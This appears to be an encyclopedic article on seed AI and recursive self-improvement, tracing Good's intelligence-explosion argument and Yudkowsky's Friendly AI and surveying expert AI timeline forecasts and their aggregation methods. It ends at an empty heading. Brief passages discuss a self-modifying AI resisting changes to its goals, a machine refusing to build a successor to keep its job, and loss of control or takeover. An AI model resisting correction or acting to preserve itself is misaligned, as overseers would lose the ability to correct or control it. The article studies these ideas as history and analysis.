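# Expert estimates of when self-improving AI will arrive, and how they affect interest in AI safety

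## What a seed AI is, and which milestones stand in for it

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) that can understand and improve its own design, so that each version helps to build a better one. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Plenty of ordinary software adjusts itself in small ways, but a seed AI improves itself well enough that further progress no longer depends on human researchers. As of December 2026, no system has reached that threshold, and expert estimates of when one will range from 2027 to the middle of the century or later.

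The date matters because people might have little time to correct a system with harmful goals if progress sped up sharply past the threshold. A good deal of research on AI safety starts from that worry, which is older than the term "seed AI".

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do better again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need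 ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Turing had expected something similar. He wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, a passage Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas. Good (1959) also described the explosion before he named it. He wrote that once someone builds, for perhaps $100 million, a machine good enough to design a better one, people can hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He also expected the change to be abrupt, because no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a critical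 size. He therefore valued the slower work of simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Even so, Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a machine that "could design a better machine" to an "explosion". Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe how each improvement makes the AI a better researcher but also leaves harder improvements to find. Suppose the first redesign brings a gain *g*, and each later round brings *r* times the previous gain. The total is *g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …). With *r* = 0.5, the total never exceeds 2*g*. With *r* above 1, each gain is larger than the last and the total grows without limit. Good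 wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which assumes that *r* does not drop below 1 early on, but he had no measurement to support that. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, analyses limits that computation itself places on the process. A system could in principle do all of its own development and still improve only modestly, so an estimate of when a seed AI will arrive is not an estimate of when an intelligence explosion will happen.

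### Seed AI and Friendly AI

Good mostly pictured machines designing their successors. He also considered a machine that refuses to build a better one for fear of losing its job, and answered that it could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Good (1962) had given much the same answer, adding that there should sooner or later be only one such "oracle", under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

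In a mailing-list message headed "Re: AI", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI". He described a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again. It stops only when it reaches the limits of its hardware, or when it is intelligent enough to build new infrastructure quickly with nanotechnology.

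The idea of a program editing its own source code is slightly out of date, because the abilities of today's language models are mostly in billions of numbers set during training, and the code around them is comparatively short. To improve its own design, such a system would have to do the research that produces the next model, which means writing the training code, choosing the data, and running the experiments.

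In 1999 Yudkowsky was not worried about a seed AI turning on humanity, but two years later he published a near-book-length treatment of how to prevent it, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). There, "Friendly AI" means producing actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term also covered the field of research that would build this property into AI. He did not mean a list of prohibitions. The part of the problem he considered unique to Friendly AI was building a system that wants to learn what friendliness is, so that it can recover from its programmers' mistakes, which he thought nearly certain.

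Yudkowsky held that friendliness must be in place before self-improvement takes off. The moment at which takeoff becomes possible depends on the system's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, not on the programmers' progress with its goals, so the system may be ready to take off long before they are. Once it can understand and resist changes to its goals, outside correction works only if its existing goals favor correction. Yudkowsky and colleagues later illustrated the point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. A mind generally keeps its goals through self-modification because it judges every change by the goals it has now, so whatever goals it starts with, benevolent or harmful, would tend to persist.

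Yudkowsky also assumed the worst about the speed of a takeoff, and compared this with planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much as expected, mostly heavy trucks. Likewise, a cautious futurist would predict a slow takeoff over months or years, with someone able to pull the plug, but a cautious designer of Friendly AI should plan for a takeoff that lasts weeks or hours and allows no second chance. (Yudkowsky also thought a fast takeoff was more likely.) His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that learned new rules of thumb. Yudkowsky rated the risk that it would take off as tiny, but observed that the only safeguard had been the impossibility of a takeoff. The Manhattan Project physicists, by contrast, had at least calculated whether a nuclear test might ignite the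 atmosphere.

He also did not think waiting would help, since more computing power reduces the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to work out a theory of friendliness.

How binding Yudkowsky's deadline is depends largely on the speed of the takeoff. If it lasts years and people test every version, they can repair many early errors. Yudkowsky himself allowed for a "controlled ascent" in which the AI holds back while its programmers catch up. People who expect slow, supervised self-improvement have less reason to accept his deadline, but they would still need a way to notice when a system has begun to resist correction.

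### Being good at AI research is enough

Good defined the machine as one that beats people at every intellectual activity, but his argument relies only on its ability to design machines. In 1959, he had required only that the machine be good enough to design a better one. Yudkowsky and colleagues made this narrower condition explicit in 2010, arguing that the first AI with humanlike ability at AI research might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures.

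Opinions differ on how little intelligence a seed AI could start with. According to the *Seed AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, it would probably start with minimal intelligence and improve from there. *Creating Friendly AI* treats that as a possibility to guard against, but also notes the more common assumption that takeoff requires near-human intelligence.

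As long as people do any part of AI research, their pace limits how fast it can go. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times as fast. At 95 per cent, it would go 20 times as fast. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebases, and that the time people spent reviewing this code had become a new bottleneck. Claude in that role is a proto-system, meaning a working system that shows part of what a seed AI would need.

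### The milestones that experts date

Surveys and forecasts seldom mention seed AI by name. They use related milestones instead, some of which would come before seed AI and others after it. High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor come from surveys of AI researchers, and the Superhuman AI Researcher comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Milestone | What it takes | When it comes, relative to a seed AI |
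|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | AI systems do the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI | Before it, while the automation is partial; with it, once complete |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones | With it, or slightly after |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No agreed definition; roughly, a system as capable as people at most intellectual work | Before, with or after, depending on the definition |
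| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | With it, or after |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people | With it, or after |

The entries for HLMI and FAOL follow from the definitions. AI research is a task and AI researcher is an occupation, so machines cannot do all tasks or all occupations while AI research still needs people. SAR is a closer match to a seed AI. A company that prefers AI systems to its best human researchers expects its research to go on without the humans. SAR may come slightly later than a seed AI, because a weaker system that could continue the research alone, but more slowly than people would, might already count as one. AGI could arrive before a seed AI if it means matching a typical adult at most desk work, since typical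 adults cannot do AI research, but not if it means matching experts in every field.

A system that does all AI research with no person involved is a seed AI, even if it cannot run a shop. It designs experiments, trains its successor and checks the result. This completes the automation of AI research, and the system also meets the SAR standard if it is better than the best human researchers. It is not HLMI, because it cannot do some of the tasks involved in shopkeeping, and it does not achieve FAOL, because shopkeeper is an occupation it cannot automate. Whether it is AGI depends mostly on how the term is defined. An expert could consistently expect this system in 2030 and HLMI in 2060.

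On Good's view, the gap between a seed AI and HLMI would be short, because the seed AI would soon design a successor that could run a shop. The counter-argument is that a research loop works best where a computer can test the results within minutes, whereas learning to handle stock and customers takes robots and trials that run at the pace of deliveries. This seems to be a crux, since it can lead people who agree on the date of a seed AI to differ by decades about HLMI. For safety, the order matters more than the length of the gap, because Yudkowsky's deadline falls when the system can improve itself, whether or not it can also run a shop.

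### What a timeline is

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone arrives. People usually summarise it by its median, the year by which they think the milestone has an even chance of having arrived. The quartiles, which show the spread, are the years by which they give it a 25 and a 75 per cent chance. Someone with a median of 2037 and quartiles of 2030 and 2060 thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the milestone arrives by 2030 and a 25 per cent chance that it arrives after 2060 or never, so she is not predicting that it will arrive in 2037.

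In 1959, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on". That gives a range from about 1972 to 1989, centred on 1979, but only on the condition that one is built within those hundred years. If "odds on" meant 60 per cent and the range covered the middle half of his conditional distribution, his overall median falls where the conditional probability of arrival reaches 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent. That is later than 1989, so a reader who took 1979 as his overall median would be more than a decade too early.

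If HLMI cannot come before a seed AI, then a seed AI is at least as likely as HLMI to exist by any given year, and its median date can be no later than HLMI's. An estimated date for HLMI is therefore also the latest sensible date for a seed AI, though it doesn't show how much earlier a seed AI might arrive. This holds only if a person's answers are consistent, and often they are not. Survey respondents have dated FAOL decades after HLMI, although machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

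### From friendliness to alignment and safety

"Friendliness" has largely dropped out of use. Its nearest successor is "alignment", the work of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. "AI safety" is broader and includes methods that would limit the damage even if alignment failed, such as monitoring a system or restricting what it can access. Yudkowsky and colleagues were already using the terms "AI safety technologies" and "AI timelines" in 2010, alongside "Friendly AI". The ideas changed somewhat along with the terms. *Creating Friendly AI* rejected restraining an AI against its will, arguing that if the AI stops wanting to be friendly, its makers have already lost. Much current safety work plans for an AI that may not share its makers' aims. Monitoring AI agents is therefore safety work today but would not have counted as work on Friendly AI in the 2001 sense, and comparisons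 of interest across the decades have to allow for that.

When an expert names a year for self-improving AI, it raises the questions of how reliable the date is and how believing it affects people's interest in making such a system safe.

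## Personal predictions by researchers, and how they turned out

Before large surveys began, most predicted dates for human-level AI came from individual researchers. They usually started from something they could measure or plan, such as the growth of computing power, recent progress in their own subfield, or a project they meant to carry out. They then had to judge how close this would bring the field to human-level AI, and most failed predictions went wrong at that step.

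### Predictions from computing power

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that a machine close to a seed AI would arrive in 1978. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good estimated the cost from the roughly 10 billion neurons in the human cortex, but he gave no calculation for the date. In his 1965 paper, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody built either machine in time, though the 1965 prediction had allowed for up to a 50% chance of this.

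The roboticist Hans Moravec based his prediction on processing power. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and projected that computers would reach that speed by 2010. According to *Moore's Law*, a page in a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, they reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. One explanation is that training a program takes far more computation than running it. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimates that a human-level program would need about 10¹⁶ operations per second to run, but around 10³³ operations in total to train. A computer just fast enough to run the program would take 10¹⁷ seconds, or about 3 billion years, to train it. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec's error was more basic, because Moravec had no good reason to assume that an AI would need the same processing power as a brain.

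Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, explain such failures more generally by distinguishing "grind", progress that comes from sustained work and money, from "insight", progress that needs an unexpected idea. People can predict grind fairly well. For example, release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was then more than 150 years old and still unproven. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, and AI forecasters have the further difficulty that they don't know which insights are missing. A forecast based on computing power treats AI as pure grind, so it holds only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed. Moravec's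 forecast failed because he did not show this.

Armstrong and Sotala also cite research finding that experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often, can break it into parts and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts when the first human-level AI will arrive is judging a unique event and may wait decades for the result. Forecasters can improve their chances of being right by building explicit models or making interim predictions. Some did, but a surprising number relied on their feelings alone.

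### Yudkowsky's guess of 2005 to 2020

Yudkowsky's early dates came from a research plan. In 2001 his Singularity Institute, founded to build a seed AI, expected that its "final-stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", as quoted in Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). The original came with the caveat that, as always in basic research, this was only a guess. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, cites Garfinkel's post but quotes the prediction differently, with the final stage of seed AI "going critical" in the same years. The milestones differ slightly, since a system "going critical" is starting to improve itself rapidly, while one that reaches transhumanity is already beyond human ability.

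Yudkowsky explained that his real guess was about 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both ends outward until the Singularity (the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence) seemed unlikely to fall outside the range. It did not arrive even within the widened range. He also had a "target date" of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year, so his figures partly reflected what he hoped to do.

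The plan included a new programming language, Flare, for writing the seed AI. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky seems to have thought that a very small and brilliant team could build a general intelligence using his own theory of how minds are organised. Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky expected far too much from a few insights and a modest amount of computing power, whereas progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing and data. Garfinkel deliberately chose examples that look bad for Yudkowsky, and acknowledges that a full review of his predictions would make him look better. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier.

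In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that in late 2002 he worked out what his 1997 AI designs would really have done, and saw that they could have killed everyone. He decided to stop the plan until he knew how to build such a system safely. His predicted date range still had 18 years left, so he changed his work because he had changed his mind about friendliness, not because a deadline had passed or his forecast had changed.

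### Predictions that are still open

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he expects the Singularity in 2045. In a Turing test, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine in writing and tries to tell them apart. Language models have passed five-minute versions, so whether Kurzweil's first prediction has come true depends on how long the test must last and how expert the judge must be.

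Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has predicted for well over a decade that human-level AI will arrive around 2028. Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, he argued that solving the safety problem of "friendliness" would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, and that anyone who tried to solve it without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He concluded that a team that insisted on finishing the theory before building was unlikely to be first.

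| Who, and when | Milestone | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machine that learns its own construction and designs a better one | 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Moravec | Computer with the brain's processing power, and with it human-level AI | 2010 | Computer came in 2008, AI did not |
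| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His institute's AI goes beyond human ability | 2005 to 2020 | Failed |
| Legg | Human-level AI | About 2028 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Passed in short versions, open for stricter ones |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Each of these people predicted a slightly different event. Only Good's 1962 prediction and Yudkowsky's were about something close to a seed AI, and both failed. Famous predictions are also a poor sample of what researchers believed, because people remember the bold ones.

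### Two early polls

Predictions were more cautious in the first known poll on the subject, published in 1973 by Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh. The year before, he had asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at adult human level. The options were 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, list the results as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 per cent. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people, which would make the shares about 0, 2, 27, 31 and 40 per cent.

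On that reading, 37 of the 62 chose 50 years or less and turned out to be wrong, as 2022 passed without such a system. The median answer was 50 years, and Grace (2015) observes in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost every later survey gave a shorter wait, typically 30 to 40 years. The survey offered so few options that someone who expected AI in 35 years might have ticked 50, but the result still counts against the idea that early researchers always thought AI was twenty years off. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a report by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, places the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that people now tend to exaggerate even the hype of that period. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

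Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reports that he had first used the questionnaire in June 1972, when ten researchers met on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. One of them, John McCarthy, had told Michie beforehand that nobody knew how long human-level AI would take, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. At the meeting, McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate" about the consequences. The group listed several dangers, including loss of control over systems too complex to understand, and then signed a conclusion that did not commit them to anything. Powell calls the claim that it was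 too early disingenuous, since the same people were willing to make forecasts and some had research funding to protect.

A second poll was held in 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. There, 123 people answered a question about when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 6 (5 per cent) said within 10 years, 3 (2 per cent) said 11 to 25 years, and 14 (11 per cent) said 26 to 50 years. Another 50 (41 per cent) said more than 50 years, and the remaining 50 said never. So far, only the 6 people who said within 10 years have been proved wrong.

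The wording probably explains part of the large share of "never" answers. *AI@50 Survey*, by AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about AI timelines, reports suggestions that respondents took "every aspect" to include consciousness and that many of them were students. The conference also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought by machine, and only 14 per cent answered "never".

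### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala counted predictions instead of relying on anecdotes. Their database, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled from the literature, held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which the predictor gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median expert's date where a prediction pooled several people. He used his own judgement for phrases like "within thirty years".

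Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular suspicions. One, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) put AI within five years of that date. This counts against the law as stated, but it does not show that people expect to die before AI arrives, because a prediction that AI will arrive thirty years before the predictor's death also counts against the law.

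The other suspicion is that people always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to matter but too distant for them to be embarrassed if they are wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence. They were more troubled by the similarity between experts and non-experts, because it suggested that expertise added nothing.

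That comparison turned out to be a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) pointed out that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Its "expert authority" label covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions carried that label. Some people, including Good, Kurzweil and Moravec, were on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons for some predictions but not for others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

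| Group | Predicts AI in 10–25 years | Predicts AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who work specifically on AGI now look much more optimistic than AI researchers in general, perhaps because optimists choose to work on AGI. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but he still saw a tendency in every group except "others" to favour dates 10 to 25 years away.

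A more serious problem is that the database covers a narrow set of people. It seems to count Michie's whole poll as one prediction, and Grace found only eleven others from before 1980. According to the Coefficient Giving report, about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts it collected came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The twenty-year pattern may therefore reflect the people who publish dates more than the field as a whole.

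Predictions still disagree after all these corrections. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* finds that they span about a century, so many must be badly wrong, although the distribution as a whole could still be informative. Apart from the very oldest, earlier and later predictions have similar distributions, which is weak evidence that predictors were not learning much from events.

### Hanson's question about subfields

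The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, preferred to ask experts about the past. For *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he began in 2012 and extended until 2017, he asked people with about twenty years in a subfield how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance from where the subfield had started to human-level ability. Hanson and a few colleagues at a 2012 conference estimated 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration.

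If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years and keeps the same pace, it has 20/*f* − 20 years to go. An answer of 10 per cent means 180 more years, and 5 per cent means 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to all of the roughly fifteen answers he had gathered and found a median of 372 years from 2020, or 2392.

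The estimates behind that median vary widely. In the table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, robotic grasping had covered less than 1 per cent of the distance to human level and natural language processing 20 per cent, while constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules) had passed human level twenty years earlier. The result also depends on who is asked. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers answered a similar question, and the 107 usable answers gave a median of only 36 years from 2020. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, while those from the eight with at least twenty years implied 142. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress was recent, so that researchers who had also worked through the slower years reported a lower average speed.

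Hanson's weakest assumption is that progress continues at a constant pace. If a subfield's ability doubles every five years and has covered 5 per cent of the distance to human level after twenty years, it will cover the rest in about 21 more years, but Hanson's formula gives 380. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their subfield was speeding up. Henry Kautz, one of Hanson's own experts, told him in 2016 that language research had come 10 per cent of the way and had noticeably accelerated over the previous five years. Because the formula assumes a constant pace, it puts human-level language ability at about 2196. By December 2026, language models were translating, answering questions and writing working code better than most people can.

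AI Impacts also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but a seed AI could arrive while robotic grasping is still centuries away from that level.

Hanson stood by his long estimate. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that AI is still too far away for it to be useful to build a research field around its risks, and he doubts that progress will come in jumps large enough to catch people without warning. He adds that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. Legg had said much the same in 2008, though his predicted date was at least eighty years earlier than Hanson's.

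## How surveys of AI researchers produce a date

One way to address a disagreement like the one between Hanson and Legg is to ask many researchers the same question and combine their answers. The best-known result comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose combined answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. Few of them can have given that year themselves. A research team calculated it from 1,714 sets of answers, and other reasonable methods would have moved it by decades.

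### The sample and the questions

The figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). For 2023 they collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 per cent. They sent the 2022 survey to a random half of the people who had recently published at two of the conferences, and 738 answered (17 per cent). Everyone in the sample had recently published peer-reviewed AI research, but few had any practice in forecasting.

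For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts first offered $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. More of the paid group answered, so AI Impacts then offered the money to everyone.

Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. For the HLMI question, respondents were told to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were also told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so a date for HLMI is when somebody could build such machines, even if nobody uses them yet. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A researcher who saw a fair chance of a war halting AI research had to set that aside, so she might expect HLMI later than her answer implies.

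The team asked for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely (the "fixed-probabilities" version). The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" version). Most other milestones used 50 years instead of 40, which was a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire that the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable. In both versions, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

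The team corrected or discarded some answers. It discarded those in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible. When someone had typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, it converted the answer, reading "2033" as ten years. In the 2023 data, it replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years.

### From three points to a curve

Each respondent's answers give only three points, so the team fitted a gamma curve to them to estimate the probabilities for other years. The gamma curve is a standard probability distribution for waiting times, in which the chance of arrival around *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*). The scale *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape *k* determines how the chance is spread over time. With *k* = 1, the chance of arrival in a given year, if it has not happened already, is the same for every year. A larger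 *k* makes an early arrival less likely. A computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three points.

A respondent who gave the median answers to the fixed-probabilities version in 2023 would expect HLMI with 10 per cent probability within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 50. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years closely fits these answers, giving about 10, 50 and 88 per cent at the same three dates.

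The curves fit other respondents' answers less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who thought a milestone 90 per cent likely within 150 years, but whose fitted curve makes it 99.98 per cent likely. The squared-difference rule counts this as an error of only ten percentage points, although the curve removes almost all of the respondent's doubt. Adamczewski judged more than 15 per cent of the fits extremely poor. But he found that replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined result, which depends far more on how the team combines the curves.

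### From many curves to one date

For each future year, the team averages the probabilities from all the respondents' curves. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50 per cent.

Suppose there are only two respondents, both with exponential curves (gamma curves with *k* = 1). One has a median of 10 years and the other a median of 100. Their probabilities of arrival within *t* years are 1 − 2^(−*t*/10) and 1 − 2^(−*t*/100). The average of the two is 50 per cent when

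2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/100) = 1,

which happens at about *t* = 26 years. By then the first respondent is 84 per cent sure that the milestone has arrived and the second is 16 per cent sure. Averaging their two medians would have given 55 years. The combined median lies much closer to the impatient respondent because her probability rises quickly, while even the patient one allows some chance of an early arrival.

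The average does not reach 90 per cent until about 232 years from now, because by then the first respondent has long been certain and any further rise depends on the second, who expects a later date. Averaged curves therefore tend to start rising early and reach high probabilities very late. When Adamczewski reran the published method on the 2023 answers about full automation of labor (FAOL), the average did not reach 80 per cent until 2843.

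Averaging the years directly would be worse, because a single "never" among a hundred respondents, entered as 100,000,000 years, would add a million years to the result. In the 2023 data, the plain mean of the answers to "in how many years will FAOL be 50 per cent likely?" is about 784,000 years.

A more serious alternative to averaging is the median, which takes the middle respondent's probability for each year. If a third person with a median of 100 years joins the pair above, the averaged curve has a median of about 46 years and the median curve has one of 100. With the real answers, the median curve rises later than the average and then overtakes it. Adamczewski prefers the median, mostly for convenience, and has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also considered averaging the odds in a way that gives extreme answers more weight. A plain average hardly changes if a sceptic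 answers 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, although 0.1 per cent is ten times as sceptical. But too many respondents answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent, and a single such answer would determine the result if the odds were averaged this way.

Averaging the respondents' probabilities is the natural choice if each respondent is equally likely to be right, but the median protects better against a minority who have misjudged the question.

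Neither method shows how much people disagree. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half of the probabilities for 2048 ran from 1 to 60 per cent. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers bunch near zero and near certainty, so an average in between describes hardly anyone. The band around the average curve in the published charts is narrow because the survey had 2,778 respondents, enough to estimate the average opinion quite precisely even though the opinions themselves are far apart.

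### The dates since 2009

The modern series of surveys began in 2009, when Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI. Their median estimate was that AI had an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts, including some of the most cited researchers in AI and the participants at two conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace, John Salvatier and three collaborators then ran the first of the larger surveys.

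| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2009 | 21 | AI passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 |
| | | FAOL | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| | | FAOL | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |
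| | | FAOL | 2116 |

The later date in 2016 does not show that experts had lost confidence, because the two surveys defined "high-level machine intelligence" differently and sampled different groups. Müller and Bostrom's definition required machines to do most professions as well as a typical human, while the AI Impacts definition requires them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who work on AGI tend to give earlier dates, as in Armstrong's corrected table.

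Comparisons within the AI Impacts series are safer, because the questions stayed almost identical. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The FAOL date moved by 48 years over that same period. The change in the sample does not seem to explain these shifts, since the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences held much the same opinions as the rest. Small technical choices also affect the dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) note in the preprint of their paper that they first reported the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, and that changes to the code and the data cleaning made it 2060.

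The drop is hard to reconcile with the same people's expectations about particular tasks. The survey also covers tasks such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model. For the 32 tasks in both rounds, the dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Of the 18 tasks whose dates the team could compare with 2016, 15 had moved later since then, even though HLMI had moved earlier. Respondents seem to base their date for HLMI on a general sense of how close human-level AI is, rather than on adding up the tasks that remain. That sense apparently changed in 2023.

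The published papers give no dates from any round after 2023. In her *FAQ* (2025), an October defence of the survey's methods, Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 round were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog listed none in January 2026. The 2023 answers are now three years old and were given before Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code.

### What the wording does

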